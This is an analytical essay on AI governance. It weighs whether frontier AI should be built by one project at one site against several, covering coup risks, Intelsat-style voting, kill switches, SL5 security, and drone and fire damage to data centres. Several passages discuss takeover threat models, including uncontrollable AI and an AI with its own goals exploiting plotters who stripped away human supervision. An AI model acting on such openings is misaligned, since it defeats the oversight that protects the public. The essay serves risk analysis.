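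The executives could fail at any of these six stages. If each stage had an independent 50% chance of stopping them, they would succeed about 1.6% of the time. But the chances are unlikely to be independent, because an operator that has silenced its engineers and auditors will find it easier to deceive a minister. If the first stage still stops the plot half the time but each later one only 20% of the time, the executives succeed in about 16% of cases. These percentages are made up, but they show why early checks matter, and why a long list of safeguards protects less than it seems to if they all depend on the same few people.

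#### Who would be most likely to try

A head of government would have an easier time than the three executives. The police and the purchasing officials would already answer to the plotter, and many of the orders would look lawful. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) estimates a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling the future. This assumes that superintelligence (AI far beyond the best humans) arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. Most of the risk involves a head of government. Routes led by a company head alone add up to only about 8%, mainly because the company's own government could see the danger and stop it.

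These numbers come from intuition and a simple model whose inputs are also intuitions, so the ranking is more useful than the percentages. One of the two largest routes is a democratic head of government working with a leading AI company, the combination a national centralised project would create. The other is an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI. A single Western project would make that less likely if it kept the democracies ahead, so not all of nonplus's estimates count against centralising.

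#### Soldiers and their equipment

In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Steckler (2026) doubts that AI could seize military force at all. The United States has more than two million troops and about 750 bases abroad. People operate most of the military's equipment, which is usually not connected to the internet. Steckler once commanded a company with roughly $400 million worth of helicopters, drones and other equipment, and says hackers could have disabled almost none of it. The armed forces also replace equipment slowly, and American nuclear command systems used 8-inch floppy disks until 2019.

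Steckler's argument is about AI that acts against everyone's wishes, but it also counts against any scenario in which executives gain control of an army by hacking. It applies less to a president, who already has authority over the troops. A coup also does not have to defeat a whole army. 80,000 Hours notes that a few battalions have sometimes been enough because other units stayed in their barracks, but it finds that coups in mature democracies have been extremely rare.

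### Would several projects be any safer?

Power can be concentrated even when there are several AI companies. Stead and Hobbs report that NVIDIA's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in early 2026, and that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced semiconductors. Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. If Cotra is right about how leads grow, one of today's competitors could become a sole holder without any government deciding that it should.

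This makes the choice between one project and several less important, but the choice still matters. A government with four suppliers can drop one that behaves badly. To keep the leader from getting too far ahead of its competitors, Forethought suggests requiring it to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. The leader might also have to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips.

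Cotra warns that keeping companies evenly matched leaves less time for safety work, because the race stays close. Cotra is more interested in requiring companies to sell any model they use internally and to train their models to obey the law instead of the company. A single site could follow both rules if an outside body could check that it did.

### Could a single project be designed to stay weak?

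Forethought describes several ways to limit a centralised project. The law could bar it from lobbying, buying advertisements or investing in media companies. A more thorough approach would let the project do only the first, most expensive stage of training and the safety tests. It would then have to share models close to its best with many private companies, which would adapt them and sell them to the public. The project would have few ways to act in the world, and the private companies could not build a rival system.

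Under this arrangement, the three executives in the scenario could reach far fewer customers and officials. But they would still have the best model, and the design depends on them handing over good versions of it on time. Forethought objects that such limits are only policy, and that a powerful project could persuade politicians to relax them. Competition limits a company whatever politicians decide, because the company loses its customers if it stops competing.

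That comparison makes competition look slightly better than it is. Companies can merge, buy up their rivals or agree not to compete, and only laws and willing regulators stop them. Having several strong companies differs from having a sole project mainly because each company has a reason to complain when someone breaks the rules, while a sole project's victims may not know that it has broken them.

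### Would people stay in control of the AI?

The argument for several projects assumes that the AI does what its holder wants. If it doesn't, who holds it matters much less, and having more projects could make things worse. Each attempt to build a very powerful system is another chance to build one that nobody can control, and one such system could be enough to cause a catastrophe. A sole developer would also have more time for safety work and could keep dangerous abilities, such as help with biological weapons, away from the public. 80,000 Hours accepts that these benefits are possible, but expects governments and companies to take greater risks as they compete to become the sole holder.

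Suppose that a single project would cut the chance of an AI takeover by a quarter but add five percentage points to the chance of a lasting dictatorship, and that both outcomes are equally bad. If the chance of takeover is 8%, the project cuts it by only two points and does more harm than good. If the chance is 40%, the project cuts it by ten points and is worthwhile. The harm and benefit are equal at 20%. Hadshar and Davidson put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10% and say they have not modelled the trade-off. Someone who puts that risk at 40% could accept everything they say about power and still want a single project.

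The two dangers can also make each other worse. People who use AI to seize a state have to give it access to weapons and government systems, and they cannot ask many people to supervise it without revealing the plot. If the AI had goals of its own, the plotters would have removed most of the obstacles in its way. Some plotters might be too afraid of this to try, but people who attempt coups do not always weigh the risks sensibly.

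## The case for one facility under shared authority

Brundage treats where AI capabilities are and who has power over them as separate questions, whereas people who argue about a sole holder mostly assume that whoever has the strongest AI system also has the power that comes with it. Brundage suggests trying to bring the capabilities together while spreading the power, since there are good reasons for both.

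The model is CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, whose member countries jointly fund and manage large particle accelerators. Brundage also mentions electricity companies, which tend to become monopolies, so governments require them to serve a wide public.

These are fairly easy cases. A particle accelerator can't help anyone overthrow a government, and Switzerland would gain very little by seizing one from its partners. A country that hosted the world's strongest AI system would have much more to gain by seizing it.

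### Brundage's four steps

The pooled civilian project that Brundage calls a "CERN for AI" would begin with a small group of companies and countries. The United States would ideally lead it, and in time every country could join.

The members would start with secure chips and data centres. Brundage observes that only small AI data centres are secure, so somebody has to work out how to secure a big one. Governments would press chip makers to add protections that individual customers lack the bargaining power to demand. The project would divide its technical secrets among teams, so that one leaker could give away only part of them. Brundage would consider this step successful once nobody could remove the weights without a highly visible series of decisions involving many people, a requirement that would stop the project's own leaders as well as spies.

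Next, the companies would work together on safety. They would attack one another's models to find weaknesses, and outside scientists could study the strongest models on site or through special interfaces without removing the weights. Members would also agree on a plan for making AI more capable. Brundage wants the public to help decide how much risk is acceptable. The public might consider, for example, whether to accept a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe in return for the next level of capability.

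The members would wait until then to combine their chips, engineers and technical secrets to build AI far more intelligent than humans. Brundage calls this the most dangerous step. Pooling resources and knowledge would probably speed up progress, because no company has most of the relevant computing power and each knows things the others don't.

Finally, the project would distribute the benefits. Its staff could use the strongest model on shared problems, such as diseases, and publish the results. Countries could have limited remote access to that model for their own problems, and freer remote access to weaker models. The project could also send weaker models to secure data centres around the world, for work that needs very quick responses. The widest access is open release, which lets anyone download the weights and which nobody can undo. Brundage leaves undecided whether the strongest model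 could ever be released this way.

The strongest model could therefore stay in one building while weaker ones ran all over the world. Brundage doesn't insist on this, and the project might spread some training runs over several sites.

Brundage would spread power over the project by requiring more parties to approve a decision as the stakes rise, much as states have to ratify amendments to the US Constitution. But a country with its own secret AI project could join and keep voting for delays while it caught up. Brundage therefore suggests leaving some decisions to randomly selected people, whose only stake in the outcome would be wanting humanity to do well.

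A random panel would be hard to bribe in advance, but most of its members would know very little about AI. They would need experts to tell them whether a model was safe, and many of the best experts would work for the project.

Nobody would have to take a big risk at first. One company could commit 1% of its computing power, a second could match it, and the first could then go to 3%. Members could also make promises that take effect only once enough others have made them. Brundage isn't sure this is the right plan overall and hasn't worked out who could sell what the project invents.

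### How Intelsat divided its votes

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) draws on the history of Intelsat, which was founded in 1964 and built the first global network of communications satellites. The United States had the technology to build one alone but chose to have partners, partly to win over developing countries during the Cold War and partly because the telephone company AT&T was planning a network that would mainly have served rich countries.

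The founding treaty, the *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966), gave each member ownership and votes in proportion to what it paid. The United States had 61%, the United Kingdom 8.4%, France and West Germany 6.1% each, Canada 3.75%, Australia 2.75% and Japan 2%. Twelve other countries, from Italy with 2.2% to the Vatican with 0.05%, held the rest. COMSAT, an American company that Congress had created for the purpose, managed the system. Any member could leave on three months' notice if it paid what it owed.

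The United States had 61% of the votes, so it could win any ordinary vote alone, and nothing could pass without it. For fourteen kinds of important decision, including budgets, large contracts and launches, it needed another 12.5 points from other members. The other 18 countries had 39 points between them, so they could block a decision if countries with more than 26.5 points refused. The Europeans had 30.5 points and could block a decision by voting together. After 60 days, however, the requirement for some of these decisions fell to 8.5 points, which was the combined share of Canada, Australia and Japan. With their support, the United States could then go ahead without any European votes.

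The treaty also let new members join, but capped their combined share at 17%. Even at that cap, the American share would fall only to about 50.6%. According to Forethought, the members in practice made most decisions unanimously.

In return for these favourable terms, the United States had promised to negotiate a permanent treaty later. The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971) tied each member's share to its use of the satellites and capped any one governor's vote at 40%. A substantive decision needed the support of either four governors with two-thirds of the votes or all but three of the governors, even if those in favour held few of the votes. A country with 40% could block the first route alone but needed three other governors to block the second. By 1996 Intelsat had 139 members and the American share was 19%, according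 to *Competitive Impact of Restructuring the International Satellite Organizations* (1996), a report by GAO, the US government's auditor.

The United States gave up its majority, which is encouraging. But the Americans expected their lead in satellites to shrink, so it suited them to take control early and make concessions later. Forethought warns that the United States may be less willing to make that trade if it expects its dominance in AI to grow.

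### An Intelsat for AI

Forethought proposes nine founding members: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea, which are essential to making chips. Taiwan is also essential, but Forethought leaves it out in the hope that China might then join as an ordinary member.

The project would hire one or more AI companies to build AGI and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than the companies would otherwise attempt. Members would need the project's approval to train any model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP. If training compute has kept growing at its earlier rate, the largest runs already use about five times that limit, though the project could change it.

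Half of the computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, so the project would be a single operator with several sites. The United States would own 52% of the project and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries that respect the training limit and don't attack members. Countries and companies could buy the remaining 23%, but companies would get no votes.

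Countries that followed the rules without joining the project would get part of the profits, restricted remote use of the models, the right to trade in AI products and a promise that the project wouldn't use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that broke the rules would lose all AI-related trade. These terms would give a country like Brazil or Indonesia some reason to cooperate, although it would have almost no say in what the project did.

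#### Who could block a decision

Ordinary decisions need a simple majority. Major ones, such as deploying a model or releasing its weights, need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Suppose countries buy the whole 23%, every share carries a vote, and the eight smaller founders have 1.875% each.

| Voting yes | Share of votes | Ordinary decision | Major decision |
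|---|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 52% | Passes | Fails |
| United States and all other founders | 67% | Passes | Passes |
| United States and the buyers | 75% | Passes | Fails, with one founder of nine |
| United States, five other founders and the buyers | 84.4% | Passes | Passes |
| Everyone except the United States | 48% | Fails | Fails |

The United States can force through any ordinary decision and block any decision. Four other founders with only 7.5% of the votes between them can block a major decision. For example, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea could stop the release of a model that every other country wanted.

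The proposal's draft treaty leaves out the founders' test. Without that test, the United States would need only 14.7 more points to reach two-thirds, and it could get them from the buyers alone. It might not need even those, because the board has seats only for countries with more than 1% of the investment, and few if any would reach that through the shares reserved for good standing. If those shares carried no votes and companies bought 12 of the 23 points on sale, only 78 points would be left to vote. The United States would have 52 of them, exactly two-thirds, and could make every decision alone. The founders' test is therefore the part of the design that shares power, and it should be in the treaty.

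#### If the project became a world government

These rules could matter far beyond the project. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) starts from the fact that somebody has to decide whom the first AGI obeys. By default, that would be the project's board. If the AI then led quickly to superintelligence, the board might be able to automate most of the economy, build an army and disarm every other state, which would in effect make it a world government. Forethought presents this as one of several possibilities. It depends on how fast AI improves, how long the improvement continues and whether the project still needs anyone outside it.

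A board of several democracies would be safer in that case than one president or company head, because the other members could oppose one that turned authoritarian. Forethought also wants each country's votes to be fixed and weighted. If votes were allocated by population, a country could create millions of digital citizens and outvote everyone else. If every country had one vote, a person in any of about 100 small countries would have at least 100 times the voting power of a person in the United States.

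Forethought's case for leaving out most of humanity is weaker. It argues that going from one ruler to 100 million represented people amounts to eight tenfold increases, while including all 8 billion adds only about one more. By that reasoning, replacing a dictator with a committee of ten would be as big an improvement as going from 800 million represented people to 8 billion, and most of the people left out would disagree. Forethought also cites a survey in 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern. The figure was lower in the countries most likely to take part, but at 31% it is still worrying.

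Like Intelsat's first treaty, this one would be temporary. Members would have to agree on permanent arrangements within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. The reason for the deadline is that people should be able to design a better system once they have had time to think and AI to help them. But the argument for a time limit is strongest if the project becomes overwhelmingly powerful, and a country that controlled such a project could ignore the deadline.

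A note in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* says that its author has become more hesitant about the idea, for two reasons. AI may speed up its own development less than the author expected, and ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to make AI do what people want.

### An allied partnership in the United States

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes a partnership between the US government, its allies and the leading AI and chip companies. The computing clusters would be in the United States, and American security agencies would guard them. Allies would contribute money, chips, energy and researchers. Belfield expects the US government to consult its allies but make the decisions itself, so the allies would probably get no votes.

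Belfield compares this to the F-35 fighter jet, which the United States developed with allies such as the United Kingdom, Canada and Norway. Countries that paid more got more of the technology and earlier access. Belfield admits that the programme also became notorious for delays and cost overruns.

Allies would still have some influence because they could complain or leave. The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only company that makes a machine essential for producing the most advanced chips, so an American project would suffer if the Dutch withdrew. That influence might not last, because once the site had all the chips it needed, the Dutch could slow its expansion but could not stop the system it already had.

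Belfield's plan is closer to a single facility than the other two. A network of sites would be less efficient, harder to secure and less reassuring to rivals worried about secret training. In one experiment Belfield cites, training a small model across scattered machines took about twice as long. However, Belfield would consider letting licensed organisations in member countries run their own copies of the finished model.

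Belfield ranks the partnership against a private project and a purely national one on seven criteria. The partnership comes first on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, resistance to misuse and avoidance of hostile competition, second on security, and last on feasibility. These rankings are Belfield's own judgements, and the top ranking for resistance to misuse is generous, since one government would make all the final decisions.

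| | Brundage | Intelsat, 1964 | Forethought | Belfield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Undecided | Members, in proportion to payments | The project, with countries and companies as shareholders | Governments and companies in partnership |
| Host | One or several sites | Satellites in orbit, with ground stations in many countries | Half in the United States, half in other founding countries | United States |
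| Votes | More approvals for higher stakes; some random selection | United States 61%, plus 12.5 points for important decisions | United States 52%; two-thirds of votes and founders for major decisions | United States decides |
| Access | Remote use up to open release | Open to all countries | Remote use, restricted for non-members | United States first, then partners |
| Exit | Undecided | Three months' notice | No terms in the draft | Allies may withdraw |

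Forethought's plan, which shares power most clearly, puts hardware in several countries. Belfield's plan puts it all in one country, the only one with a real vote. The location of the hardware matters because a member whose vote is ignored can do very little unless it has a working data centre on its own soil.

### If the host seizes the building

Forethought wants every founder's leaders to have access to kill switches for the data centres. It also wants to encrypt the weights and divide them so that six of the nine founders must cooperate to use them. One way to do this is Shamir's secret sharing. Suppose the decryption key is a number, and any two of three founders should be able to recover it. The project draws a random straight line that crosses the vertical axis at that number, then gives each founder a different point on the line. Any two founders can combine their points to find the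 line and therefore the key, but one founder alone can't work out the key because a line through a single point could cross the axis anywhere. To require six founders out of nine, the project would use a curve that takes six points to determine.

This protects the weights in storage, but a running model needs them in usable form. Brundage wrote that the protected parts of existing chips were too small for a full-size model. If that is still true, a government that took over the site while the model was running might get the weights without anyone else's permission.

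Kill switches would deter a seizure only if they were likely to work. Suppose the host gets 52% of the project's value by cooperating, while seizing the site gets it everything if the switches fail and nothing if they work. The host would then expect to gain more by seizing the site only if the chance of failure were above 52%. But sole control of a superintelligence might be worth far more to a government than the income from a shared one. If it were worth twice as much as the whole shared project, the threshold would fall to 26%.

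If each founder could use the switches alone, New Zealand could shut down the whole project, and so could hackers who broke into New Zealand's controls. Forethought also thinks the United States might refuse to accept the switches. As a fallback, it proposes that each founder own some of the chips and be able to destroy its own share.

Shutting the system down remotely would be harder at a single site, where the host's soldiers could cut the cables before a foreign government sent the signal. Requiring permission to run may work better than sending an order to stop. Belfield describes chips that would begin a training run only after every party had approved it cryptographically. With a similar lock on running the model, the chips would sit idle if the host cut the cables, unless its engineers could break the lock. Such chips still need development.

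### Stalling, secret projects and slow decisions

A member could also do harm without seizing anything. Under Forethought's rules, four founders could keep postponing a new model while one of them built its own in secret. Belfield thinks a joint project would make it harder for the United States, at least, to hide a training run, because its partners would need to know the run's timing and size. To detect secret projects elsewhere, Brundage relies on intelligence agencies, records of chip sales and clues such as scientists who suddenly stop publishing.

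The plans differ most over China. Belfield considers a joint project with China neither feasible nor desirable, though the partnership could share edited test results with China to show that it wasn't preparing a surprise attack. Brundage thinks that members can't put off the question of China for long, and that China might join if the early work on security were open enough. The obvious precedent is the Baruch Plan, a failed United States proposal in 1946 to put atomic energy under international control. Brundage argues that AI differs because it began in companies instead of armies and because very few firms can make the equipment for advanced chips, but concedes that a CERN for AI might fail in the same way.

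Shared control may also be too slow. Intelsat started quickly for an international body. Its founders signed the treaty two years after Congress passed the law that led to it, the first satellite went up eight months later, and the network covered the world by 1969. But the computing power used to train the largest AI models has recently grown about fivefold a year, and at that rate it would grow 25-fold during two years of negotiation. Intelsat also became slower as it grew. GAO reports that by 1996 some of Intelsat's owners thought its lengthy decision-making was badly suited to new technology.

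Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) proposes giving other countries influence over only a small number of decisions and letting the United States run the project from day to day. This would keep the project moving, but daily decisions can have a large combined effect. The United States could choose the staff, the experiments and the timetable, and the other founders might not vote on a model until it was finished and everyone was impatient to use it.

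### Whether an inspectorate should come first

Some critics think a CERN for AI is the wrong goal. They think governments would probably fund a new public laboratory that would stay years behind the leading companies. Merging those companies would do far more for safety, they argue, but the companies' leaders would never agree to it. The critics would rather have governments agree on limits that no developer may cross, then create an inspectorate to check compliance. Their model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have called for something similar for AI.

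Supporters of a joint laboratory can reply that, even with inspectors, companies would still race each other up to the limits. As Brundage complains, the best safety engineer would still help only one company, which might not be the one with the most capable AI. An inspectorate also wouldn't give other countries a share in the system or a vote on its use. The critics answer that researchers already know of many precautions that companies don't take, so governments need the power to enforce them more than they need another laboratory.

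Belfield proposes both an allied partnership and an International AI Agency. The agency would check each country's regulation of advanced AI, and countries without certified rules could not import the best chips. It could also oversee the partnership and any licensed copies of the partnership's models. Belfield warns that the plan could take years or decades to set up, as its nuclear equivalent did, and that it depends on the strongest AI continuing to need enormous numbers of chips.

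The case for setting up the inspectorate first is stronger. A joint project meant to be the only one would need inspectors anyway, and they would be useful even if governments never built the project. The main argument for preparing both at once is political. Forethought thinks a sudden shock could make leaders willing to accept an international project they would reject today, and they would then have little time to work out who votes on what.

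## Whether one site is safer from theft, attack and breakdown

Shared votes are of little use if a spy copies the system or a missile destroys it. Keeping the system at one site makes theft harder, but it also means that a single attack or accident can stop everything. The operator can rebuild after an attack or a fire, though nobody may have the system in the meantime. A theft doesn't deprive the operator of the system, but somebody else will probably have a copy for good.

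Theft and sabotage can happen together. National security professionals told Harris and Harris that a rival state might watch an American laboratory get close to superintelligence, steal what it needed, secretly sabotage the laboratory and finish the work at home. If the laboratory had the world's only such system at one site, the rival could end up with the monopoly.

### What SL5 asks for

RAND's scale rates defences by the attackers they can probably stop. Security Level 3 (SL3) covers criminal gangs and insiders, SL4 covers the ordinary operations of the most capable states, and SL5 covers most of those states' top-priority operations. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of what SL5 would require. It assumes an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts whose skills are years ahead of anything publicly known, with years to work and up to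 $1 billion to spend.

In the draft, the weights stay in "weight enclaves", groups of machines that are each housed in a single facility. The enclaves have no internet connection and run only code that staff have tested and cryptographically signed. Nobody may write and run code there interactively. The rooms have shielding to keep signals in, no windows if safety codes allow, and at least two people with security clearance present at all times. A wider network, also cut off from the outside world, can link an enclave to offices and other data centres. Its traffic passes through two encryption devices from different suppliers, in case one has a flaw.

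The draft also calls for a physical limit on how fast data can leave an enclave, so that a thief who gets past the other defenses still can't take the weights out quickly. A model with a trillion weights stored at one byte each takes up a terabyte. At a limit of one megabyte a second, copying it out would take about 12 days.

A limit that low would suit a research site much better than a public service. At about four bytes per token, roughly 8,000 instances could send out everything they wrote. The 11 million instances estimated earlier for Colossus 2 would produce a terabyte of text in about 13 minutes. To let all that text out, the operator would have to set the limit far higher, and a thief could then hide the weights in the traffic.

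SL5 doesn't require single-site deployment. An operator could have several enclaves and move large amounts of data between them on encrypted disks. But training one model across several enclaves would be very awkward, and Thiergart and colleagues aren't sure that any long-distance link can be made safe from a capable state. If no link can be made safe, operators will have a strong security reason to train in one place, though they could still run the finished model in several.

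Parts of the standard are beyond anyone's current abilities. AI chips on the market lack some of the protections it requires, and their makers generally don't promise that the chips will withstand physical attacks. Nobody can reliably detect training data that a skilled attacker has poisoned. Thiergart and colleagues also doubt that a private company can vet its staff thoroughly enough without government help.

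### Where the leading developers stand

The 2026 essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading companies at roughly level 3, with a few measures from level 4. Anthropic, for example, restricts which programs can run on its systems and limits outgoing traffic, but it enforces the traffic limit in the network, while level 4 requires enforcing it in the hardware.

The essay also lists recent lapses at Anthropic. In April 2026 an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview, a model the company had released to only a few organisations. Unauthorised access to a model is less serious than theft of its weights, because the company can still cut off the access.

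Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap is unusually open about how hard the next steps in security are. In May 2026 the company doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes of its main workflows under extreme security and planned to start running models in isolated environments soon. The prototypes mainly tested how much productivity staff would lose, and the company postponed physical security of the same standard. It aims to complete most of a long list of security improvements by July 2027.

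In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi notes that Anthropic's policy names level 4 in its recommendations for the whole industry and calls for protection against insiders, including the chief executive. Insiders, as well as spies, might steal the weights.

Anthropic thinks AI could fully automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. Thiergart and colleagues want companies to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to activate it within six months of deciding to. If both are right, the system could exist a year or more before any site is secure enough to hold it. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national programme to reach SL5 sooner.

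Limited time is a practical argument for a single site. It takes years to construct secure buildings and vet staff thoroughly, so an operator could probably finish one SL5 facility well before it could finish five.

### Harder to rob and more worth robbing

Forethought compares one Western AI project with several. A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail, more money to spend on them and probably the government's best protection. It would also be a more valuable target, so it might provoke more serious attacks sooner, before its defences were ready. Forethought can't tell which effect would be larger.

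Some weak points increase with the number of projects, and others with the number of people and buildings. A single project could therefore give spies more ways in if it employed more people than the separate companies would have combined.

Forethought thinks a merger would probably do more to stop less capable groups from stealing the weights than to stop China. Stronger defences would make the theft too hard for most attackers, but China has the means to keep trying.

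This argument is about the number of projects, and it is weaker when applied to the number of sites. The weights are worth the same to a thief wherever they are. An operator without rivals would attract the same spies whether it had one site or five, but five sites would give them more places to try. The extra motive for theft therefore comes from having a sole operator, and using one site adds little to it.

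The number of sites does affect the motive for sabotage. An enemy who destroyed one of five sites would achieve fairly little and might start a war, whereas destroying the only site would stop the whole system.

### A cheap attack on an expensive building

In November 2024, Harris and Harris visited an AI data centre with former special forces operators and intelligence professionals. One operator judged that a strike costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key component. When Harris and Harris asked how long repairs would take, the data centre's security lead said, "A year? Six months at least." They conclude that an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 could disable a $2 billion facility for more than six months.

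That figure combines one person's opinion of the attack with another's opinion of the repairs, and nobody tested either. The published report also blacks out the details, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. However, both people had relevant experience, and the repair time is long because many critical components have waiting lists of several years. A government could move a national project to the front of the queue, but Harris and Harris think the delay could still decide a close race.

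They also say that simple, cheap additions to the building would block the least expensive versions of the attack. That helps the case for a purpose-built site, whose designers could include these additions from the start. But the team found other serious weaknesses.

### The Gulf strikes of March 2026

In early March 2026 Iranian drones hit data centres belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. The United States and Israel had just attacked Iran, which struck back at Gulf states that host American bases. *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) reports that drones hit two AWS facilities in the United Arab Emirates directly, and another landed close enough to one in Bahrain to damage it. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water used to fight the fires did further damage.

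AWS divides each of its regions into at least three "availability zones", separate groups of data centres with their own power and cooling, all within 100 kilometres of one another. If one zone fails, customers who have spread their work across zones can carry on in the others. But the drones hit two of the three zones in the Emirates, and The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services* reports about 60 disrupted services. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* says the usual recovery plans failed because they did not allow for losing two zones at once.

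At the end of April, AWS still listed 37 services in the Emirates as disrupted and expected repairs to take several more months, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). AWS's Bahrain region had lost a second zone that month, which took the whole region offline.

On September 15, more than six months after the strikes, AWS announced that some of the damage was permanent. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026) reports that AWS could not restore anything stored only in the Bahrain region or only in one of the three zones in the Emirates. AWS was still working on the other two zones and promised its next update on Bahrain in early 2027.

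Most customers were working again long before that. AWS says that most of them had moved to other regions, using backups or data they could still reach (Haranas 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). They could move because AWS has 39 regions, whereas the operator of a single-site system would have no other site to use.

These were ordinary cloud data centres in a war zone, so the strikes are weak evidence of how often a remote American site would be attacked. They are better evidence of how long repairs take after an attack. The repair times are at least as long as the security lead's guess, although AWS had to repair several buildings during a conflict.

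They also suggest how far apart two sites need to be. A second building across the road protects against a small fire, and one 50 kilometres away might protect against a flood or a local power failure. Neither distance helps much against a country that can reach both sites with drones. AWS's guards, fences and cameras were meant to keep out intruders and are no use against an attack from the air, and the same is true of most of what SL5 adds.

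### The fire in Daejeon

A data centre can fail without being attacked. On September 26, 2025, a lithium-ion battery caught fire at the South Korean government's data centre in Daejeon while workers were moving backup batteries. The fire directly damaged 96 government systems, and officials shut down more than 500 others, partly because the cooling had failed. Post offices, identity checks and many other public services stopped working. Some services returned within days, but others took months.

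The fire destroyed all 858 terabytes of data on G-Drive, an online storage system where civil servants kept their work files. The government had no outside backup, and officials said there was too much data to copy elsewhere.

The equipment that started the fire was there to keep the data centre running during a power cut. Most of the systems that went down had not burned, but they depended on the same building as those that had. A large AI site would also have large quantities of batteries, cooling equipment and high-voltage electrical gear together. Designers can separate this equipment with walls to make it less likely that one fire will stop everything, but the halls may still share a power connection or water supply.

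### Whether a rival would attack to stop the project

Some strategists expect governments to sabotage AI projects even in peacetime. They argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate every other state, and that a superintelligence nobody could control would endanger them all. Rivals would therefore see a bid for AI dominance as a threat to their survival. They could start by spying, then secretly corrupt training runs, then openly hack power and cooling systems, and finally bomb data centres. A government that expected this would have little reason to make the bid.

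Supporters call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They want governments to say in advance what would provoke each response. They also want data centres built far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. They don't expect the threat to restrain terrorists, and rely on tracking AI chips and guarding model weights instead.

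Critics doubt that AI resembles nuclear weapons closely enough for deterrence to work the same way. Early-warning systems can detect a missile launch, but a better algorithm may leave no trace outside the laboratory, so a rival might attack too late or over a false alarm. There is also no agreed line between commercial progress and a bid for dominance. An attack might delay the victim by only a few months, since it could rebuild, and bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could start a far worse war. The threat of attack also gives governments a reason to hide, bury or duplicate their data centres, which would make the next attack harder to carry out and probably larger.

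MAIM is most plausible when the whole project depends on one known building. Rivals could watch it, and they would know what to hit. They might even be more willing to let the project continue if they were confident they could stop it later. A second, secret site would take away that confidence. Making the system safer from attack could therefore make rivals more likely to attack early, while they still thought an attack would work.

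Harris and Harris would accept that risk. They want the site defended well enough that no one could disable it anonymously, so that the United States could credibly threaten to retaliate. MAIM's supporters also rely on threats, but they would threaten whoever builds the system.

The Gulf strikes are weak evidence for MAIM, because Iran was already at war and its Revolutionary Guards said they attacked Amazon for supporting the American military. The strikes do count against the idea that governments would treat a private company's data centres as off limits.

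### How many sites to have

More sites make theft more likely, as the earlier leak example showed, but a complete shutdown less likely. Suppose now that each site has a 5% chance of destruction in a given year and a 2% chance of leaking the weights, and that all these risks are independent. With n sites,

chance of losing every site = 0.05ⁿ

chance of at least one theft = 1 − 0.98ⁿ

| Sites | At least one theft | At least one site lost | Every site lost |
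|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 4.0% | 9.8% | 0.25% |
| 3 | 5.9% | 14.3% | 0.01% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 22.6% | 0.00003% |

Dividing the same number of chips among more sites replaces rare total shutdowns with more frequent partial ones. The average loss stays the same, at 5% of capacity a year in every row.

Adding a second site cuts the chance of a total shutdown by 4.75 percentage points and raises the chance of theft by 1.96 points, so it is worth having unless a theft would be more than about 2.4 times as bad as a shutdown. A third site cuts the chance of a shutdown by only another 0.24 points and raises the chance of theft by another 1.92, so it is worth having only if a shutdown would be at least eight times as bad as a theft. With these numbers, most operators would be choosing between one site and two.

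Whether to use one site or more depends on what the system is for. If a few thousand researchers use it, one site looks better, because a shutdown delays their work while a theft could permanently give a hostile state the same abilities. If hospitals and power companies can't function without it, the case for a second site is much stronger, because a shutdown could kill people within days.

#### Shared weaknesses

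Real sites share suppliers, so two sites on different continents could easily have the same faulty or sabotaged component. Harris and Harris report that one Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes about 70% of the world's baseboard management controllers, small chips that monitor servers even when the servers are off. Most transformer substations contain parts made in China.

Suppose a shared fault has a 1% chance each year of disabling every site at once, and each site's total risk is still 5%. With two sites, the chance of losing both is then about 1.2%, nearly five times the figure in the table. Adding more sites can't bring the chance of losing them all below 1%. The operator would do better to buy the second site's equipment from different suppliers than to build a third site with the same equipment.

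Shared weaknesses also reduce the extra theft risk from having more sites. If half of each site's 2% chance of theft comes from a software flaw that all the sites have, five sites have about a 5.9% chance of at least one theft instead of 9.6%. The number of sites matters less when they have more in common.

#### A determined attacker

The table also assumes that an attacker tries equally hard whatever the operator does. If having only one site doubled the theft risk there to 4%, one site would be no safer from theft than two. The risk would have to reach 9.6% to match that of five sites. But as argued above, thieves mostly want the weights, so they would probably try about as hard with two sites as with one.

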